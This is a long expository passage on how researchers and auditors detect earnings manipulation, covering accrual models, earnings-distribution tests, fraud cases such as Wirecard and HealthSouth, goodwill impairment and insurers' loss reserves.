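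Over the two years, the firm has gained 50,000, the full amount of an honest allowance. It can't gain more from this account unless its sales grow. Fictitious sales have no such limit, but they leave unpaid invoices that somebody has to explain. The SEC alleged that two executives at Regal Communications routed the company's own money through their private companies to pay its fictitious invoices.

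Banks and insurers help to separate the two explanations. An insurer's reserves can be many times its annual profit, so it could commit a large fraud using estimates alone. Yet financial companies made up only 12% of the misstating companies in Dechow and colleagues' data, compared with 21% of companies generally. We would not expect this shortfall if estimates were rare in the SEC's cases mainly because they were too small to support a large fraud. The figures therefore favour the explanation that misstated estimates are hard to prove, but only modestly, because banking and insurance supervisors may deal with some cases themselves and the financial category includes property companies.

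Accruals before the alleged misstatements are harder to interpret. Working-capital accruals, which include unpaid invoices and inventory, averaged 6.8% of assets in the earlier years and 6.9% in the years the SEC identified. Managers may have used up the flexibility the rules allowed before turning to fraud, which would support the size explanation. Dechow and colleagues also suggest that the earlier accruals could reflect manipulation that the SEC could not identify or prove. Or managers may have been too optimistic, building up inventory and selling on credit to weak customers in the hope of growth that never came.

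Both explanations are probably partly right, but researchers can't currently say how much each contributes. Enforcement counts are therefore a poor guide to which accounts managers misstate most often. The SEC's list would contain few cases about delayed asset write-downs whether managers rarely delayed them or often did so and nobody could prove it.

### Easy to check, but not checked

Some of the best-known frauds were in accounts that an auditor could have checked easily. Wirecard, a German payments company, reported €1.9 billion of cash in bank accounts that a trustee supposedly held for it in the Philippines. In June 2020, its auditor, EY, refused to approve its 2019 financial statements because it could not confirm that the cash existed. Two Philippine banks said documents showing the balances were false. Wirecard then acknowledged that the cash probably did not exist and filed for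 insolvency within days.

EY approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that for more than three years EY did not ask a bank in Singapore to confirm directly that it held up to €1 billion of Wirecard's money. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard. An auditor who accepts documents from the company or its associates, without confirmation from the bank, is checking only whether they can produce convincing ones.

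HealthSouth, a US chain of rehabilitation hospitals, used one account that was hard to check and another that was easy. In a 2003 complaint, the SEC alleged that the company had overstated its earnings by at least $1.4 billion since 1999. Hospitals usually receive less than their list prices because insurers negotiate discounts. HealthSouth's staff understated these discounts, which raised reported revenue. The SEC noted that individual entries were difficult to verify because the discounts were estimates without a paper trail.

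Every bookkeeping entry needs a matching one, so staff matched the extra profit by adding fictitious property and equipment at individual hospitals to the balance sheet. Anyone could have checked whether the equipment existed, but staff knew that the auditors questioned only additions above a certain amount, widely reported as $5,000, and kept each entry below it. Hiding $1 billion this way would take more than 200,000 entries.

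A random sample would have made the scheme much riskier. Suppose 5% of a company's small additions are fake. An auditor who picks 60 of them at random has about a 95% chance of including at least one fake (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), and may discover it by asking to see the equipment. An auditor who examines only additions above the threshold, however carefully, will find none of these fakes.

The two sides of the entry also make it harder to say where a misstatement is. A researcher could correctly place the HealthSouth fraud in a hard-to-audit estimate, based on its effect on profit, or in physical equipment, based on the balance sheet. If a dataset records only one side, the choice of side could determine what researchers conclude about where managers hide misstatements.

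Predictable audits may be a large part of the problem. *Changes in Audit Attitudes Keep Managers Honest*, from the Smith School of Business, describes an experiment in which simply auditing more projects did not deter managers from manipulating earnings. Managers did hold back when they saw auditors change their approach in neighbouring divisions, even though their own divisions were due for less attention than the year before. An investigator who wants to know where a manager felt safe therefore needs to find out what the auditors usually did and what the manager knew about it.

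### Sorting errors from irregularities

Enforcement cases are a small and unusual group, so many researchers use restatements instead. A company issues a restatement when it corrects accounts it has already published. The US Government Accountability Office compiled a list of about 2,300 restatements from 1997 to 2005. Dechow and colleagues chose not to use it because it included many small corrections, regardless of managers' intent. They cite research by Plumlee and Yohn suggesting that many restatements happened because companies had misinterpreted the rules.

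*The importance of distinguishing errors from irregularities in restatement research* (Leone, Hennes and Miller, 2008) proposes a way to sort restatements into irregularities and errors. A restatement counts as an irregularity if the company described the misstatement with words such as "fraud" or "irregularity", if the SEC or the Department of Justice investigated it, or if there was another independent investigation, for example on behalf of the company's board. All other restatements count as errors. Fang, Huang and Wang used a classification of this kind in the work on camouflage described in the previous section.

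Most of the restatements that Hennes and colleagues classified as irregularities led to class-action lawsuits alleging fraud, but only one of the errors did. When companies announced the restatements, their share prices fell by 14% for irregularities and 2% for errors. Separating the two groups also changed the researchers' conclusions about whether chief executives and finance chiefs lose their jobs after a restatement.

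These checks are less independent than they appear. Investors read the same announcements as the researchers, and news of an investigation can lower the share price by itself. Lawyers often sue after a large fall, with or without clear evidence of a false statement. The size of the misstatement could also explain all of these outcomes, since a huge honest mistake may lead to an investigation, a price fall and a lawsuit. A stronger test would compare errors and irregularities of similar size. An even better one would compare the classifications with emails or testimony that later showed what managers knew.

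The "irregularity" label is probably more reliable than the "error" label. A restatement counts as an irregularity if there is some positive sign of suspicion and as an error otherwise, so a deliberate misstatement that left no evidence would count as an error. Companies also have reason to describe a misstatement as a mistake if they can.

This is a particular problem for hard-to-audit accounts. When a company finds that customers have paid less than it expected, it ordinarily charges the difference to the current year as a change of estimate and does not restate earlier years. The furniture firm's 30,000 shortfall would enter a database of restatements only if someone showed that the original 2% was wrong given what the firm knew at the time.

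A made-up example shows how much this could distort a comparison of locations. Suppose managers deliberately misstate revenue 100 times and bad-debt allowances 100 times, and investigators can prove intent in 60 of the revenue cases but only 10 of the allowance cases. A researcher who looked only at confirmed irregularities would conclude that dishonest managers misstate revenue six times as often as allowances. Any unproven cases that led to restatements would count as honest errors, and if all 130 did, 90 of them would be in bad-debt allowances.

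## Statistical tests on published accounts

Enforcement cases and restatements contain only the misstatements that somebody caught. Researchers can also look for manipulation in the published accounts of companies that nobody has accused. They need to estimate what the figures would have been if managers had not manipulated them. Many tests estimate a company's normal accruals and treat the rest as suspicious. Others look for an unusually large number of companies reporting results just above a target.

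### Estimating normal accruals

The most widely used method comes from *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations* (Jones, 1991). When US companies ask for protection from foreign competitors, the US International Trade Commission investigates whether imports have harmed them. This gives the companies a reason to look unprofitable during the investigation. Jones tested whether their accruals were lower than their business could explain.

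Her model predicts accruals from a few published figures:

accruals / A = α₁ × (1 / A) + α₂ × (change in revenue / A) + α₃ × (PPE / A) + residual

A is the company's total assets at the start of the year, and PPE is what its property, plant and equipment originally cost. Dividing by A puts large and small companies on the same scale. Revenue is in the model because a company that sells more usually has more unpaid invoices and holds more stock, so α₂ is normally positive. PPE accounts for depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on buildings and machines. Depreciation lowers profit without using cash, which makes it a negative accrual, so α₃ is normally negative. The 1 / A term is an ordinary constant divided by A, like the other terms.

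Researchers estimate the coefficients by regression, either from the same company's other years, as Jones did, or from other companies in the same industry and year. They then apply the coefficients to the company they suspect. The residual is the discretionary accrual, the part of accruals that the model of normal business does not explain.

Suppose the furniture firm has grown since its first year. It starts a later year with assets of 2,000,000 and PPE that cost 800,000, and its revenue rises by 400,000. It reports a profit of 180,000 on cash flow of 120,000, so its accruals are 60,000, or 3% of assets. With invented coefficients, the model gives:

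| Term | Firm's figure | Coefficient | Expected accruals, % of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / A | 1 / 2,000,000 | 10,000 | +0.5 |
| Change in revenue / A | 0.20 | 0.10 | +2.0 |
| PPE / A | 0.40 | −0.06 | −2.4 |
| Total | | | 0.1 |

The discretionary accrual is 3% minus 0.1%, or 2.9% of assets. That is 58,000, about a third of the firm's profit.

This version understates manipulation when a finance director invents credit sales, because the fake sales raise revenue as well as accruals, and the model attributes some of the extra accruals to normal growth. In 1995, Patricia Dechow, Richard Sloan and Amy Sweeney proposed a modified Jones model, which subtracts the rise in unpaid invoices from the rise in revenue. If the furniture firm's unpaid invoices rose by 150,000, the modified model treats only 250,000 of its revenue growth as normal. Expected accruals fall to −0.65% of assets, and the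 discretionary accrual rises to 3.65%, or 73,000.

The firm may have done nothing wrong. Perhaps it won a large customer that pays slowly, which the model has no way of knowing.

### Planting manipulation to see if the tests find it

Nobody knows how much manipulation real accounts contain, so Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney added known amounts to real companies' figures and checked whether the models detected them. The textbook chapter *Earnings management* repeats part of their study, using US companies from 1950 to 1991.

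When no manipulation had been added to the accounts, a test designed to wrongly flag 5% of companies for inflated profit flagged 10.3% under the Jones model and 10.6% under the modified version. A cruder method, which treats a company's average accruals in other years as normal, flagged 6.5%. The extra false alarms may occur because the simple version of the test ignores that a prediction for a new year is less certain than the model's fit to the years used to estimate it. The 1995 study corrected for this.

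Low power, meaning that a test misses most of the manipulation it looks for, is harder to fix. In the textbook's version, the models generally found well under half of the planted manipulations that were smaller than 10% of assets, because honest accruals vary too much from year to year. The median standard error under the Jones model was 7.3% of assets, so one company's discretionary accrual has to reach roughly 13% of assets before it stands out, far more than the furniture firm's 2.9%. The average company's whole profit is only about 4% of assets (Feng, Shan and Taylor, 2017, *How Test Power Impacts Research Relevance*).

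The textbook also leaves out banks and insurers, because the data needed to calculate their accruals are often missing. Many studies do the same. The standard tests therefore provide little evidence about loan losses and insurance reserves, which are among the hardest estimates to audit.

Researchers usually deal with the noise by testing groups of companies. If 100 companies share an incentive, averaging across them largely cancels their unrelated ups and downs and should leave any push in a common direction. But averaging does not remove an error that the whole group shares.

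### Growth and profitability

Companies about to sell shares have a reason to inflate their profit. They also tend to be growing, and a growing company may build up inventory long before the sales arrive. The Jones model assumes that each extra unit of revenue adds the same amount to accruals, so fast growth can look like manipulation. *The effects of firm growth*, by Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh, examines this problem, which could affect many studies of share offerings and acquisitions.

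Financial trouble can distort the model's estimates in either direction. Unsold goods raise accruals as they pile up, then lower them sharply when the company writes them down. In Jones's own study, a company that imports had really harmed may have had a lot of worthless stock. She found that discretionary accruals were especially low in the year the commission completed its investigation. That timing supports the manipulation explanation, but the damage from imports may also have been worst that year.

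A subtler problem is that researchers who select companies because they report high profits will find positive discretionary accruals even if no manager has manipulated anything. *Estimating discretionary accruals in the cross-section of firms* (Fiechter and Wallmeier, 2026) illustrates this with an extreme case in which every company truly earns 10% of its assets. A company that reports 13% must then have accruals that are 3 points too high, whether through manipulation or honest error. True profitability varies in practice, which weakens the effect but does not reverse it.

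*Performance matched discretionary accrual measures* (Kothari, Leone and Wasley, 2005) controls for profitability by pairing each suspect company with another in the same industry and year that has a similar return on assets, then subtracting the second company's discretionary accrual from the suspect's. If the furniture firm's match has a discretionary accrual of 2% under the modified model, the firm's own figure falls from 3.65% to 1.65%, or 33,000. Three reasonable versions of the method have now given estimates of 58,000, 73,000 and 33,000 for the same accounts.

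Matching reduces false alarms, but the second company brings its own noise. If both companies' figures are equally noisy and unrelated, the difference between them varies about 41% more than either one alone. Feng and colleagues compare how often each method detected inflated profits in groups of 100 companies:

| Planted overstatement, % of assets | Modified Jones model | With performance matching |
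|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% | 12.8% |
| 2 | 38.0% | 26.8% |
| 4 | 88.4% | 60.0% |

Matching fails to detect an overstatement of 4% of assets in 40% of groups, even though an overstatement that large would double the average company's profit. Finance executives surveyed by Dichev, Graham and colleagues estimated that the typical distortion is about a tenth of earnings. For a company that earns 4% of its assets, that is 0.4% of assets, less than half the smallest amount in the table.

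Researchers have not settled on one version of the Jones model. Fiechter and Wallmeier cite a count in which, of 93 studies in leading journals from 2016 to 2020, 26 used the modified Jones model, 26 added cash flow and 42 added a control for profitability. They argue that the model should include cash flow if the researcher picked the suspect companies effectively at random, and profitability if the researcher picked them by reported profit. *Accounting for uncertainty* (2021) averages across several models.

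### Matching accruals to cash

In 2002, Patricia Dechow and Ilia Dichev proposed a model based on the idea that an accrual is often a forecast about cash. When the furniture firm set its bad-debt rate at 2%, it was forecasting that customers would pay 280,000 of what they owed. Any difference between that amount and what they later paid was an error in the accrual.

Published accounts don't trace individual payments, so the model applies the same idea to totals:

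change in working capital = β₀ + β₁ × last year's cash flow + β₂ × this year's cash flow + β₃ × next year's cash flow + residual

A large residual means that changes in unpaid invoices, stock and unpaid bills did not match the cash that came before, during or after the year.

The model needs the following year's cash flow, so it cannot be used to detect problems when the accounts are published. It covers only working capital, which excludes goodwill. It also measures only how accurate the accounts are, so it cannot distinguish honest errors from manipulation.

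### Trying the models on known frauds

Jones, Krishnan and Melendrez (2007) (a different Jones) tested these measures on 118 companies that the SEC had charged with fraud between 1988 and 2001. All of them had overstated their income, so a good measure should have given them positive discretionary accruals. But discretionary accruals were negative in 27% of the fraud years under the Jones model and in 39% with performance matching, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

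After the researchers controlled for factors such as company size and profitability, discretionary accruals from the Jones, modified Jones and matched models were not significantly associated with fraud. Total accruals were, and so were the residuals from the Dechow–Dichev model, which added information beyond total accruals. But these residuals were also the only measure associated with restatements that did not involve fraud. Although that sample had only 25 company-years, one would expect this result from a measure that detects bad estimates, whatever their cause.

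In a 2011 study of enforcement cases, Dechow and colleagues likewise found that the modified Jones and performance-matched models were worse than plain accruals at identifying misstating companies. They concluded that adjusting for industry and performance adds a lot of error.

Plain accruals may also do better partly because they pick out the kind of company that ends up in an enforcement case. The accused companies were expanding. Their cash sales were also rising, which surprised the researchers, who had expected them to inflate credit sales. The adjustments are designed to remove such differences between companies. If growing companies are more likely to commit fraud, or to get caught, removing the effect of growth also removes a useful clue. Picking out these companies helps an auditor choose where to look, but it is weaker evidence that the accruals themselves are false.

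### Ball's objection and the reply from reversal

In 2013, the accounting researcher Ray Ball called the literature on earnings management "scandalous". According to *Detecting Earnings Management* (Chardonnens, 2023), he objected that the models treat every departure from predicted accruals as the manager's choice, although nobody knows what accruals would have been without manipulation. He also asked why researchers who believed their results did not send regulators a list of the worst companies. *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management* (Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek, 2025) adds that Ball found the implied amounts of manipulation implausibly large. He doubted that academics could detect distortions that auditors, with much better information, had missed.

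The last point is weaker than it looks, because the auditors surveyed by Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley had noticed many attempts that they let pass, some for lack of proof. Even so, if an auditor with access to a company's records cannot tell whether an estimate is honest, a regression on a few published totals is unlikely to do so.

The models are more convincing when researchers know which companies wanted lower profits and when. Godsell, Welker and Zhang, in *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe*, studied a setting much like Jones's. They found evidence that companies lowered their reported income, but did so less if they were raising money from investors, who prefer higher profits. Poor performance alone would not obviously explain that difference, though companies able to raise money may also have been financially healthier.

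Tests can also use the fact that manipulated accruals have to reverse. Suppose a manager adds 40,000 to this year's profit by delaying an expense. Next year's profit is then 40,000 too low, and the swing between the two years is 80,000. A company whose accruals are high because it is growing steadily doesn't show this swing. Dechow, Hutton and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Earnings Management*, found that looking for the reversal as well as the original increase raised the power of their tests by around 40%. It also made the tests less likely to mistake other differences between companies for manipulation.

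The researcher has to know roughly when the reversal will come. Feng and colleagues cite the objection that this is difficult in theory and impossible for anyone monitoring companies in real time. The delay can be long for an insurance claim, and managers influence when a company writes down goodwill. A manager can also hide a reversal by manipulating again the following year.

This reply answers the complaint that the models confuse growth with misstated accruals, but it doesn't show whether a misstatement was intentional, because honest errors also reverse.

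### Too many small profits

Some tests don't require an estimate of normal accruals. If profits across thousands of companies follow a smooth curve, the number of companies should not change suddenly at zero. In 1997, David Burgstahler and Ilia Dichev reported that US companies had too few small losses and too many small profits. They also found too few companies with profits just below the previous year's. They estimated that 30% to 44% of companies heading for a small loss had managed their earnings to report a profit instead.

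Suppose four neighbouring earnings bands, running from modest losses to modest profits, contain 300, 220, 460 and 420 companies. If the distribution were smooth, the second band, just below zero, would contain roughly the average of its neighbours, (300 + 460) / 2 = 380, but it contains 220. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 20, so it is unlikely to explain a shortfall of 160.

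This is better evidence of intent than a large residual, because honest errors would not make earnings cluster just above zero. But the test cannot identify which of the 460 companies pushed their earnings above zero, or which account they used to do it. Some may have offered customers a discount in December and reported the sales correctly.

Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton argued in 2005 that researchers had partly created the gap themselves by how they selected companies and scaled profits. Burgstahler and Dichev had divided profit by the company's market value. Suppose one company loses 1 cent per share and another earns 1 cent. Investors usually pay less for loss-making companies, so the first company's shares might cost $5 and the second's $20. The loss is then 0.2% of the share price and the profit only 0.05%. Scaling puts the loss four times as far from zero as the profit, so fewer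 companies appear just below zero. Taxes can have a similar effect because they usually shrink profits more than they shrink losses.

Researchers have found a similar jump at analysts' forecasts. Scaling is a less obvious explanation there, because researchers can measure that jump in cents per share. Yim notes that researchers mostly agree that the jumps exist but disagree about the cause.

If managers cause the jump at zero by adjusting accruals, companies with small profits should have unusually high discretionary accruals. Researchers have struggled to find this, and Roychowdhury's *Earnings management through real activities manipulation* cites one study that failed to. This is weak evidence against accrual manipulation, because a company needs very little extra profit to turn a tiny loss into a tiny profit, and the models of discretionary accruals miss much larger amounts. Managers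 may also have raised profits by changing how the business operated rather than by adjusting accruals. Roychowdhury found some evidence that companies did this to meet analysts' annual forecasts.

Yim's model shows that auditors may help shape the pattern. Managers in the model raise profit in poor years and save some of it in good years, so reported profits cluster near the target from both sides. The resulting curve is continuous, but its steep part can look like a jump when a researcher sorts the companies into bands.

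The auditor in the model reverses a manipulation when the expected cost of letting it pass exceeds the trouble of arguing with the client, so larger manipulations are more likely to be removed before publication. The published figures mix companies whose manipulation survived with companies whose auditors removed it, which can produce a sharp peak near the target on top of a broader spread. Managers still manipulate earnings in this model, but a researcher who assumed that every company just above zero had been just below it before any manipulation would misjudge how many companies manipulated their profits and in which direction.

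Changes over time have not settled whether managers cause the jump at zero. One earlier study credited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 with removing the jump in the United States, which would suggest that managers had been causing it. Chardonnens and two co-authors found a gradual decline instead of a sudden drop. They suggest that the dotcom boom may have distorted the earlier comparison by adding many companies with almost no sales, some of which reported small losses. In Europe the jump barely changed.

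Gerakos and colleagues use reversal to test companies near a target more directly. They compare companies that met analysts' fourth-quarter forecasts exactly or beat them by 1 cent with companies that missed by 1 or 2 cents. The first group's profits were less persistent, and the difference came from higher accrual expenses later, as we would expect if managers had put off expenses to reach the forecast. There is little reason to expect honest errors to be much more common on one side of a 1-cent line.

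Among companies whose annual profit rose slightly without any growth in sales, the best fit was a mixture of about 65% accrual manipulation and 35% real changes, such as cutting advertising. This split depends on the assumption that all manipulated accruals reverse within a year, which is reasonable for many unpaid invoices but not for slow insurance claims.

### A tenth of a cent

Companies usually report earnings per share in whole cents. A company that earned 14.4 cents reports 14, while one that earned 14.5 reports 15. If each has 100 million shares, their profits differ by $100,000, far less than any test of accruals could detect.

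Nadya Malenko, Joseph Grundfest and Yao Shen recalculated companies' earnings per share to a tenth of a cent and counted the final digits. Each digit should appear about a tenth of the time, but 4 appeared too rarely, as if managers had added the small amount needed to round up to the next cent. The researchers called this quadrophobia. Companies that persistently avoided the digit were more likely to restate their accounts later or face SEC enforcement.

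This test has an unusually clear benchmark, because growth, poor performance or an honest mistake about bad debts should not make a company avoid 14.4 cents in particular. But an accountant could find $100,000 in almost any account, so the missing 4s do not show which one changed.

The SEC has since done something close to what Ball suggested. In 2020, it announced the first cases from a programme that used data analysis to look for companies manipulating earnings per share. It alleged that Interface, a flooring company, had made unsupported accounting adjustments, often when it expected to miss analysts' forecasts. It also alleged that the bank Fulton Financial had delayed reversing an allowance against the value of its rights to service mortgages. The reversal then added a penny per share in a quarter when the bank would otherwise have missed the forecast. Investigators can use patterns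 in published numbers to decide where to look, but they still need the company's records to establish what happened.

### Warning signs and machine learning

In a 2011 study, Dechow and colleagues combined several warning signs into an F-score rather than isolating discretionary accruals. The F-score compares a company's estimated risk of misstatement with the average. The full version uses accruals, soft assets, performance, market data and signs such as a fall in staff relative to assets. Over half of the misstating companies scored at least 1.4, compared with about 20% of public companies. The misstating companies' average scores rose for up to three years before a misstatement and fell quickly afterwards.

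Even a useful score produces mostly false alarms when misstatements are rare. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 companies have misstated their accounts. A threshold of 1.4 would flag about 200 companies, of which perhaps 10 would have misstated their accounts. The risk in the flagged group is then 5%, compared with 2% among all 1,000 companies. A flag could therefore justify extra audit work, but not an accusation.

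Feng and colleagues argue that researchers worry too much about false alarms, while auditors have more to fear from missing a fraud. They assumed that a miss costs 10 to 50 times as much as a false alarm and set each test's threshold to minimize the total cost. Tests based on discretionary accruals still missed 84% of overstatements. These tests classified about 90% of companies correctly, but when nearly all companies are innocent, a test that flagged none of them would be right at least as often. A score built from simple warning signs, including changes in sales, inventory and bad-debt reserves, missed no more than about 25% of overstatements. The score had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to SEC cases similar to those used to test it.

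One use of machine learning is to predict normal accruals more accurately. Chardonnens used several machine-learning methods to predict the following year's accruals from 447 variables. They generally beat ordinary regression, but even the best made fairly large errors, so Ball's basic difficulty remains, at least with published data.

The other way is to predict misstatements directly. *Predicting material misstatements using machine learning* (Parker, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combined raw financial data with information about the audit and the company. Its model beat existing benchmarks at forecasting misstatements one and two years ahead. The most useful predictors included whether the company was foreign and how much it had set aside for interest and penalties on uncertain tax positions. These could help an auditor or regulator decide where to spend time, though neither shows that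 a manager meant to deceive anyone.

Models of this kind learn from misstatements that have already been identified. If investigators can prove fake sales more easily than dishonest estimates, the training data will contain many examples of fake sales and label many companies with dishonest estimates as clean. Testing the model on later cases from the same source will not reveal the problem, because their labels will have the same errors.

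## Single accounts tested against incentives and later outcomes

Nobody knows what a company's total accruals would have been without manipulation, but researchers can estimate the unmanipulated level of a single account more accurately if they know what should move it. Goodwill should fall when an acquired business loses value, and an insurer's reserves should match the eventual cost of its claims. Researchers can then examine which companies departed from these benchmarks and what their managers stood to gain.

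Growth alone can raise a company's accruals before it sells shares, which can be mistaken for manipulation. *Do Firms Issuing Equity Manage their Earnings?* (Beaver, McNichols and Nelson, 2000) examined insurers' loss reserves instead. It found no extra manipulation before share offerings. The same data showed that financially weak insurers managed their earnings, so the test could detect manipulation when it was present. Earlier findings about share offerings may have reflected growth rather than manipulation, although insurers may behave differently from other companies.

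### Goodwill after a fall in the share price

Until 2001, US companies charged part of their goodwill against profit every year. A new standard replaced this with the yearly test for lost value, which originally had two steps. Suppose a business unit has net assets of 500 million in the accounts, including 200 million of goodwill. Managers first estimate the value of the whole unit. If their estimate is 510 million, the test ends and the company writes off nothing. If it is 420 million, they then value the unit's other net assets, say at 330 million. That leaves 90 million for the goodwill, so the company writes off 110 million.

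A manager who wants to avoid the write-off only needs to justify an estimate above 500 million, and can cite their own plans for the unit as a reason. If the plans fail, the manager can blame the economy.

Ramanna and Watts (2012), in *Evidence on the Use of Unverifiable Estimates in Required Goodwill Impairment*, looked for companies that probably should have written off goodwill. They selected companies that had goodwill and whose market value fell below their book value (the net assets in their accounts) and was still below it a year later. Between 2003 and 2006, 124 company-years met these conditions. In 86 of them, or 69%, the company wrote off no goodwill.

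This doesn't show the managers were dishonest. The accounts may have overvalued something other than goodwill, since the rules for buildings and machines are more lenient. Or managers may have had good news that investors lacked, such as a large contract they expected to win. The standard setters had hoped managers would use the test to convey such information.

Ramanna and Watts tested the good-news explanation by looking at share purchases and later returns. If managers thought the shares were too cheap, the company had reason to buy back shares, and the managers had reason to buy some themselves. If the good news was real, the shares should also have done better over the following year.

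The tests of the self-interested explanation used loan terms and chief executives' pay. Some loan agreements include a covenant, a condition that the borrower's net worth or profit stay above a set level. A goodwill write-off reduces both, so it can force managers to renegotiate the loan. It can also cost a chief executive a bonus that depends on profit.

| | No write-off | Write-off |
|---|---|---|
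| Company bought back shares, on balance | 24% | 24% |
| Insiders bought shares, on balance | 22% | 18% |
| Average share return over the next year | 22.9% | 17.2% |
| Median share return over the next year | 12.4% | 13.3% |
| Loan covenant that a write-off could affect | 78% | 63% |
| Chief executive received a cash bonus | 57% | 39% |

None of the differences in the first four rows is statistically significant. The returns cover only the 96 companies with suitable share-price data. The annual reports did not support the good-news explanation either. Companies that kept their goodwill intact were more likely to publish reports that scored as unreadable (78% against 59%). This could be obfuscation, but an honest explanation of a complicated valuation may also be hard to read.

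The last two rows only marginally support the self-interested explanation. If companies with and without write-offs were equally likely to have these covenants, chance would produce a gap this large about 9% of the time. For bonuses, the figure is about 7%. Researchers often require a figure below 5%, but Ramanna and Watts accepted anything below 10%.

The sample was so small that a single company could have changed either result. The percentages imply that 24 of the 38 companies with write-offs had a relevant covenant. If 25 had, the 9% would have become about 16%. If one more company in the same group had had a bonus, the 7% would have become about 13%. In the eight regressions that controlled for other differences between companies, covenants were significant in two and bonuses in four.

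Another weakness of the bonus result is that Ramanna and Watts recorded whether the chief executive received a bonus in the year of the possible write-off. A write-off lowers profit, so it may have been why some chief executives got no bonus. Pay contracts signed before the year began would have been a better measure of the incentive.

The results on tenure were more consistent. Long-serving chief executives, who were more likely to have made the acquisition themselves, wrote off less goodwill in all eight regressions. So did companies whose other assets and debts were hard to value. We would expect both results if managers avoided write-offs when they had a reason to and could get away with it.

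The small sample also weakens the evidence against good news. Buybacks were equally common in the two groups, but the data are compatible with a true difference of about 16 percentage points in either direction. Ramanna and Watts acknowledge that their tests may also have low power because a buyback can raise the share price, so the companies with the best news may have recovered and dropped out of the sample.

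They checked for this using all 366 companies whose market value had fallen below book value in the first year. Buybacks or insider purchases occurred at 41% of those that stayed below book value and 28% of those that recovered, the reverse of what the concern implies. They also applied the buyback test to companies under the previous goodwill rules, where 36% of companies without write-offs bought back shares, compared with 22% of those with write-offs. Buybacks can therefore distinguish the two groups in some settings, but the older rules let many companies avoid recording goodwill, so the samples are not closely comparable.

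### Companies that waited

Ramanna and Watts compared companies that kept their goodwill intact with companies that wrote some off. This comparison can miss honest managers if some of the write-offs were unnecessary, because shares in an overcautious company may recover as strongly as shares in a company whose managers rightly expected an improvement.

Laurion, Robinson and Tice (2025), in *When is the lack of a goodwill impairment informative?*, therefore used a hindsight check. They took companies whose market value was below book value but that had not significantly written down their goodwill, and counted how many recovered within a year. About 47% did, and the researchers treat those companies' decisions not to take a significant write-down as justified.

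Some of these companies would have recovered regardless of what their managers knew. Among similar companies with no goodwill, 35% recovered, so the 12-percentage-point difference is a better guide than the 47% to how much the managers' decisions revealed. Recovery was also more common at companies with a Big Four auditor, more analysts or more institutional investors. Closer monitoring may have prevented unjustified decisions, but these companies may also have been stronger businesses.

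One company's recovery doesn't show that its manager foresaw it, and a manager whose company failed to recover may have been sincerely optimistic. A year of share prices is only a rough check on an estimate that depends on many years of future cash flow.

*Goodwill impairment after M&A* (Potepa and Thomas, 2023) tracked 893 large acquisitions for ten years. Its model of when companies write off goodwill flagged 349 of them as likely to need a write-off. Companies made one in the first flagged year in only 15% of these cases. By the third year, they had done so in 35%, and another 30% of the acquisitions had improved enough that the model no longer flagged them. Potepa and Thomas count both groups, 65% in total, as complying with the rules. Another 15% remained flagged for all three years without a write-off, and the rest were harder to classify. Potepa and Thomas found only a weak relationship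 between write-offs and managers' incentives.

Potepa and Thomas point out that their model learned what was normal from companies' actual behaviour, so if every company delayed its write-offs, it would classify the delay as normal. They found some reassurance in outside evidence that the median company's market value was 94% of book value in the year of the write-off, which means many companies acted at around the point that Ramanna and Watts used as a warning sign.

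Potepa and Thomas's generous two-year deadline is harder to assess. Companies can't reverse a goodwill write-off, so an honest manager has good reason to wait to see whether a decline is permanent. But two years may also give a dishonest manager time to collect another bonus or leave.

In *Empirical Goodwill Research*, Amel-Zadeh, Glaum and Sellhorn (2023) review 79 studies and conclude that goodwill figures reflect both the state of the business and managers' incentives. They caution that a statistical association with incentives does not show that incentives dominate. They would like standard setters to stagger new rules across companies, or assign them at random, so that researchers can measure their effects. Existing studies give good reason to think that some managers delay write-offs for their own benefit, but don't establish how many do.

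### What the claims eventually cost

Insurers' loss reserves can be checked better in hindsight because claims eventually have to be paid. Suppose a car insurer sets aside 100 million for accidents that happened in 2020. By the end of 2025, it has paid 90 million and expects to pay another 20 million. The accidents now look likely to cost 110 million, so the original reserve was too low and 2020 profit too high, each by 10 million, ignoring tax. US regulators require property and casualty insurers to publish these revisions, so researchers can calculate the error without a model of normal accruals.

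The check isn't completely independent, because the last 20 million is another of the insurer's own estimates. This matters more for claims that take decades to settle.

As with the furniture firm's bad debts, a wrong estimate is not necessarily biased. If courts unexpectedly award larger damages in 2023, an honest insurer's reserve for 2020 will prove too low, and so will its competitors'. A researcher who studies a few bad years may therefore see only shortfalls. A stronger test combines the hindsight check with a comparison of insurers that faced similar surprises but had different incentives to report low reserves.

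*Optimistic Reporting in the Property-Casualty Insurance Industry* (Petroni, 1992) compares financially weak insurers with strong ones. Weak insurers have more reason to understate their reserves, because lower reserves make them look better able to pay claims. Petroni found that their managers did bias reserves downward relative to other insurers, after accounting for economic conditions they could not control. *In-House Provision of Corporate Services* presents later data in which the average errors of weak and healthy insurers had opposite signs in each year from 1999 to 2002. A surprise that hit all insurers alike would not produce that difference.

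Weak insurers might be bad at forecasting. An insurer that honestly underestimates its claims will set its reserves too low and charge too little for its policies, and those low prices could be why it became weak. *Property-Liability Insurer Reserve Error* (2012) confirms that weak insurers understate their reserves more than others, but casts doubt on the idea that they do so to avoid attention from regulators. Many earlier findings also turned out to depend on how researchers defined the error.

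The same work found that insurers overstate reserves when doing so saves tax or helps offset regulators' limits on their prices. Poor forecasting alone would not obviously explain why reserves move in whichever direction benefits the insurer.

Many businesses refuse to buy insurance from a company with a low credit rating, so an insurer just short of the rating it needs has a lot to gain from reporting higher profit. Eastman (2017) found that insurers below their target rating managed their reserves to raise income, but found no evidence of this at insurers that had reached their target. Eastman also found reserve management related to executive pay, but only at insurers owned by shareholders.

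Researchers can also compare reserve errors with reported profit, but this is riskier because the errors themselves change reported profit. Suppose two insurers each truly earn 10 million, and honest mistakes make one insurer's reserves 5 million too low and the other's 5 million too high. They report profits of 15 million and 5 million. Low reserves then coincide with high reported profit, although neither insurer has manipulated anything. Researchers call this the ex-post problem.

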